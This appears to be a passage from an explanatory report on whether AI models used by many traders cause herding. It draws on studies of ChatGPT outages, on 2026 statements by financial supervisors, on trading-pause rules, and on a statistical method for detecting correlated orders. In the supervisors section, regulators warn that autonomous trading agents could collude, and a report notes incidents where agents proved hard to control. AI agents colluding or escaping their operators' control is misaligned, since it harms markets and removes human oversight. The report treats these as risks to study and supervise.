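| What the firm's AI agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
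| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The survey covers financial services in general, so many of these agents may be unrelated to trading. In the speech *Agents of change*, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research (Breeden, 2026).

Asking a chatbot for investment advice is much more common. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) cites surveys in which over 40% of retail investors said they used generative AI to inform their decisions. ChatGPT had 77% of the traffic to the 60 most popular AI tools in April 2025. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025) found that hedge funds sharply increased their use of generative AI after ChatGPT appeared, and that adopters earned 3% to 5% more per year than non-adopters, after adjusting for risk.

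These people read an answer and then decide for themselves, so they are not copies in the sense used here. But if one chatbot gives thousands of them similar advice, they could still place similar orders.

### Trading while ChatGPT is down

ChatGPT sometimes fails for an hour or two during the trading day, usually for technical reasons unrelated to the stock market. Researchers can compare trading during these outages with trading at normal times.

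Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied eight outages between February and August 2023 and found that share trading fell significantly. Two articles from Singapore Management University, where the study originated, give different figures for the drop. It is roughly 10% of average volume in Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* and roughly 6% in Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*. The drop was larger for companies that had just released news and for those with more shares held by institutions that trade frequently.

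Chong reports that trading did not fall markedly until about 30 minutes after a ChatGPT outage began. The delay suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to understand information, not to place orders. If autonomous copies had been trading through ChatGPT, their orders would have stopped at once.

He examined a longer period and focused on retail investors. The study covers 2,340 US stocks and 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024, which lasted 101 minutes on average. It compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the five previous trading days. For example, ChatGPT failed at 12:41 pm on March 20, 2023, and stayed down until after the market closed. He compared each stock's trading that afternoon with its trading on the afternoons of March 13 to 17, leaving out March 15 because ChatGPT had also failed that day.

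Stock market data do not label retail orders, so he identified them by their prices. US brokers often send retail orders to dealers who improve on the best public price by a fraction of a cent.

| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | −5.6% |
| Number of retail trades | −6.3% |
| Price impact | −15% |
| Effective spread (a measure of trading costs) | −4.4% |
| Volatility within five-minute intervals | −9% |
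| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Volatility shared by an industry | −20.6% |
| Volatility shared by the whole market | −27.5% |

Share prices also moved together less during outages. Within an industry, the strongest common pattern explained 14.1% of price movements, compared with 20.8% at the matching times. He concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike, so errors that used to cancel out now move the whole market.

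Retail investors' response to overnight price moves supports the concern about trend-following. When ChatGPT was working, they bought slightly more after falls and sold slightly more after rises. During ChatGPT outages, this tendency was nearly six times as strong. The researcher infers that ChatGPT draws investors' attention to the same news and makes them less likely to trade against a price move, which leaves the market with fewer buyers when prices fall.

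### Did the orders line up?

The most direct test gives He's argument less support. If ChatGPT pushed investors' orders in the same direction, retail trading should have been more one-sided when it was working, with clearly more buying or clearly more selling. He found no significant difference between times when ChatGPT was working and times when it wasn't.

The balance between retail buying and selling also fluctuated less when ChatGPT was available. He treats this as a sign of coordination, since people who agree have less reason to swing between net buying and net selling. But by the formula σ²/N = 1 + (N−1)ρ, traders whose orders are more correlated should produce larger swings unless they all stay on one side for the whole period, which would have made trading more one-sided. Part of the difference may be due to the number of trades, since with 6.3% fewer trades, the percentage of buyers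 would vary about 3% more by chance.

In He's study, the evidence that investors overreacted is also mixed. After heavy retail selling when ChatGPT was working, prices fell slightly further over the next 15 minutes but had recovered three to five days later. This pattern disappeared during outages, although most estimates of the difference are only weakly significant. However, shares that retail investors bought during outages did worse over the next three days than shares they bought at other times, so buyers seem to have done better with ChatGPT.

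The fall in market-wide volatility is surprisingly large for a 6% drop in retail trades. Professional investors lost access to ChatGPT too, and Cheng and colleagues found that trading fell more in stocks owned by short-term institutions. The choice of comparison days may also matter, because the week before the outage of March 20, 2023, followed the failure of Silicon Valley Bank and was unusually volatile. Any afternoon would probably look calm compared with that week. That outage was only one of 21, but it made up about 9% of the total outage time.

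The results for retail trading barely changed when He excluded days of major economic announcements. As a further check, He dated each outage one day earlier than it happened and found no significant drop.

### Calmer prices or slower ones?

Cheng and colleagues also found smaller price movements during ChatGPT outages, but they attribute them instead to fewer investors trading on information. They found that trading with generative AI made share prices more informative in the long run. Prices can therefore be less volatile without ChatGPT and still be further from fair value.

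*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* also finds that prices absorbed information more slowly during outages. Its theoretical model combines the two explanations. Early users of language models make prices more accurate by trading on better information, but as adoption spreads, users' shared errors grow and accuracy eventually falls. Cheng similarly told Lee that the benefits appeared when relatively few people traded with ChatGPT, and that if nearly everyone used one tool, there would "only be one voice in the market".

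He cites a 2025 study by Even-Tov and colleagues that found a different result for a longer interruption, Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. During the ban, the correlation across investors' holdings rose and their portfolios became more volatile, which suggests that ChatGPT had been helping some investors to diversify.

An outage can show what happens to the whole market when many people lose a popular tool for an hour or two, but not what the tool had advised. The study by He had no records of investors' questions, ChatGPT's answers or individual accounts. Some investors may have switched to Claude or Gemini, which would make the measured effects too small. These studies also can't show whether it matters that everyone was using the same model. Ten equally popular chatbots might have increased trading just as much and given much the same advice.

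Comparing different kinds of outage could help with this last problem. LeCompte, in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, describes a March 2026 study by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic of outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The study separates severe outages at one provider from outages at several. If investors can easily replace one model with another, only outages at several providers should have much effect.

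### What supervisors said in 2026

The Bank of England has become more concerned over the past year. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Parliament's Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Breeden rejected this in an April 2026 letter and said the Bank was simulating how AI might affect markets, with a focus on herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

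In the June speech, Breeden warned that agents that respond alike to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. One possible safeguard is a mechanism to "limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". Breeden also said that the Bank's rules were not designed for autonomous agents, and that having a person check every action would probably be unrealistic.

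The simulations are part of Project Logos, which the Bank runs with the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank) and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (which is owned by central banks). Language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market so that researchers can try to find out which features of the agents' design lead to herding. Breeden described the work as experimental and gave no results.

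The project may also test whether agents could pursue public goals as well as their customers' profits. This would be difficult in practice because an agent that tries to protect the market by not selling could lose money for its customer. Customers could avoid that loss by choosing a broker whose agents have no such goal.

In a November 11 speech, *Principals and Agents* (Bank of England, 2026), Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and make it harder to trade (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

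The FPC published its own assessment two weeks later. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) refers to recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control agents, individually or in groups. It also warns that shared technologies and providers are making financial firms more dependent on one another. But according to Business Quarter, the FPC considers the use of agents in systemically important parts of finance limited so far, and wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. Agents could amplify a shock even if each one works as intended.

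The same report describes a real case of crowding, which it attributes to hedge funds rather than AI agents. Many hedge funds borrow heavily to trade several countries' government bonds using similar strategies. Information the Bank gathered from market participants suggests that some of these funds cut their positions during 2026 and helped to push up French borrowing costs. The effect on UK government bonds was limited. For now, supervisors are more familiar with the danger from leveraged funds holding similar positions than with the danger from copies of one model.

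US authorities have done less that directly addresses copies of one model. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent SEC chair Paul Atkins 13 questions about correlated trading and herding by AI agents at brokerages, as Wang and Saxena report. In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on the risks of financial models. The new version does not cover generative and agentic AI, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*. In the European Union, existing rules require investment firms to test trading algorithms before using them and to monitor them in real time. The EU's markets regulator holds a firm fully responsible for an algorithm even if another company supplied it.

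### How trading pauses work

US exchanges already have two kinds of automatic pause. The first stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither limit applies in the last 35 minutes of trading. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The 7% limit stopped trading on four days in March 2020.

The second is Limit Up-Limit Down, the limit on individual shares that appeared in the false-headline simulation. It is 5% for most large companies. If a share hits the limit and trading stops, the pause lasts at least five minutes, and an auction then sets a new price.

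A trading pause gives people time to check a headline and decide whether to buy. During the Emulex hoax, Nasdaq halted trading in the company's stock, which gave investors time to learn that the press release was false. Copies of one AI model may use the time less well, since they may send the same sell orders when trading resumes if their information has not changed.

Both pauses also have gaps that matter for copies of one model. The limit for a single share moves with its average price, which is why trading never paused in that simulation. A share that falls 1% a minute is only about 2.5% below its five-minute average, so it could lose 14% in a quarter of an hour without a pause. The market-wide limits depend on the index, so they can miss losses like those of August 2007, when the index rose on two of the days that market-neutral funds were losing heavily.

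If Breeden's proposal reacted to faulty models as well as to prices, a supervisor could stop one model's orders and let everyone else keep trading, provided it could tell which orders came from that model. Otherwise it would have to stop the whole market, including investors willing to buy. Stopping one model could also do harm if its copies were the main buyers of underpriced shares.

Many firms might not be able to carry out such an order quickly. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks had no way to shut down an AI model in an emergency or no procedure for reporting its failures. They also reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found that none could halt trading without first waiting for the language model to respond.

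### What supervisors would need to see

If a supervisor suspects that accounts at several brokers are running the same model, existing records show who ordered what and when, but not which model generated the orders. A broker might know which model is being used if it supplies the agent, but perhaps not if customers connect their own. The model's provider receives requests from many brokers' customers, but doesn't necessarily see the resulting orders.

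*AI Agent Observability in Finance* argues that firms should record which model, version, prompt and settings the agent used for each decision, what information it received and when. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence, since it may not reflect the real reason for a trade. Rerunning the model may not help either, because it can answer differently the second time. None of the studies in the survey recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

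To detect copies that trade alike, a supervisor could start with much less. Each broker could report how many accounts running each model version bought and sold in every five-minute interval, with no customer's name attached. Suppose 10,000 accounts run model X, they buy as often as they sell, and their typical imbalance is 2,000 orders. The variance of their net order flow is then 4 million, or 400 per trader. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the correlation between two accounts:

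ρ = (σ²/N − 1)/(N − 1) = 399/9,999 ≈ 0.04

The 10,000 accounts therefore trade like 25 independent investors. To find how much of this correlation comes from news that affects everyone, the supervisor can compare them with 10,000 other accounts that run model Y. It can multiply the two groups' net order flows in each interval, average the products, and divide by the number of pairs, 10,000 × 10,000. The result is the correlation between an account with model X and one with model Y. If the average were 1 million, this correlation would be 0.01, and the remaining 0.03 would be specific to model X's accounts.

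If all of these accounts are with one broker, the correlation could also come from that broker's standard prompt, news feed or selling rules. To check, the supervisor would have to compare accounts that run model X at two brokers. A correlation of 0.04 between them would point to the model, and 0.01 would point to the broker's system. This comparison is impossible unless both brokers record the model version in the same way.

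Supervisors would also need to know the accounts' selling rules, borrowing and holdings, because these determine how much the accounts might have to sell in a crisis. Supervisors could learn little from orders placed in calm months about a loss limit that no account had yet reached.

With such records, model updates could be better natural experiments than outages. When a provider replaces one version with another, every copy changes on the same day, while other traders' models stay the same. If orders from copies at different brokers shifted together that day and other orders did not, the model would be the likely cause. The comparison would be stronger if a broker moved only half of its customers to the new version at first.
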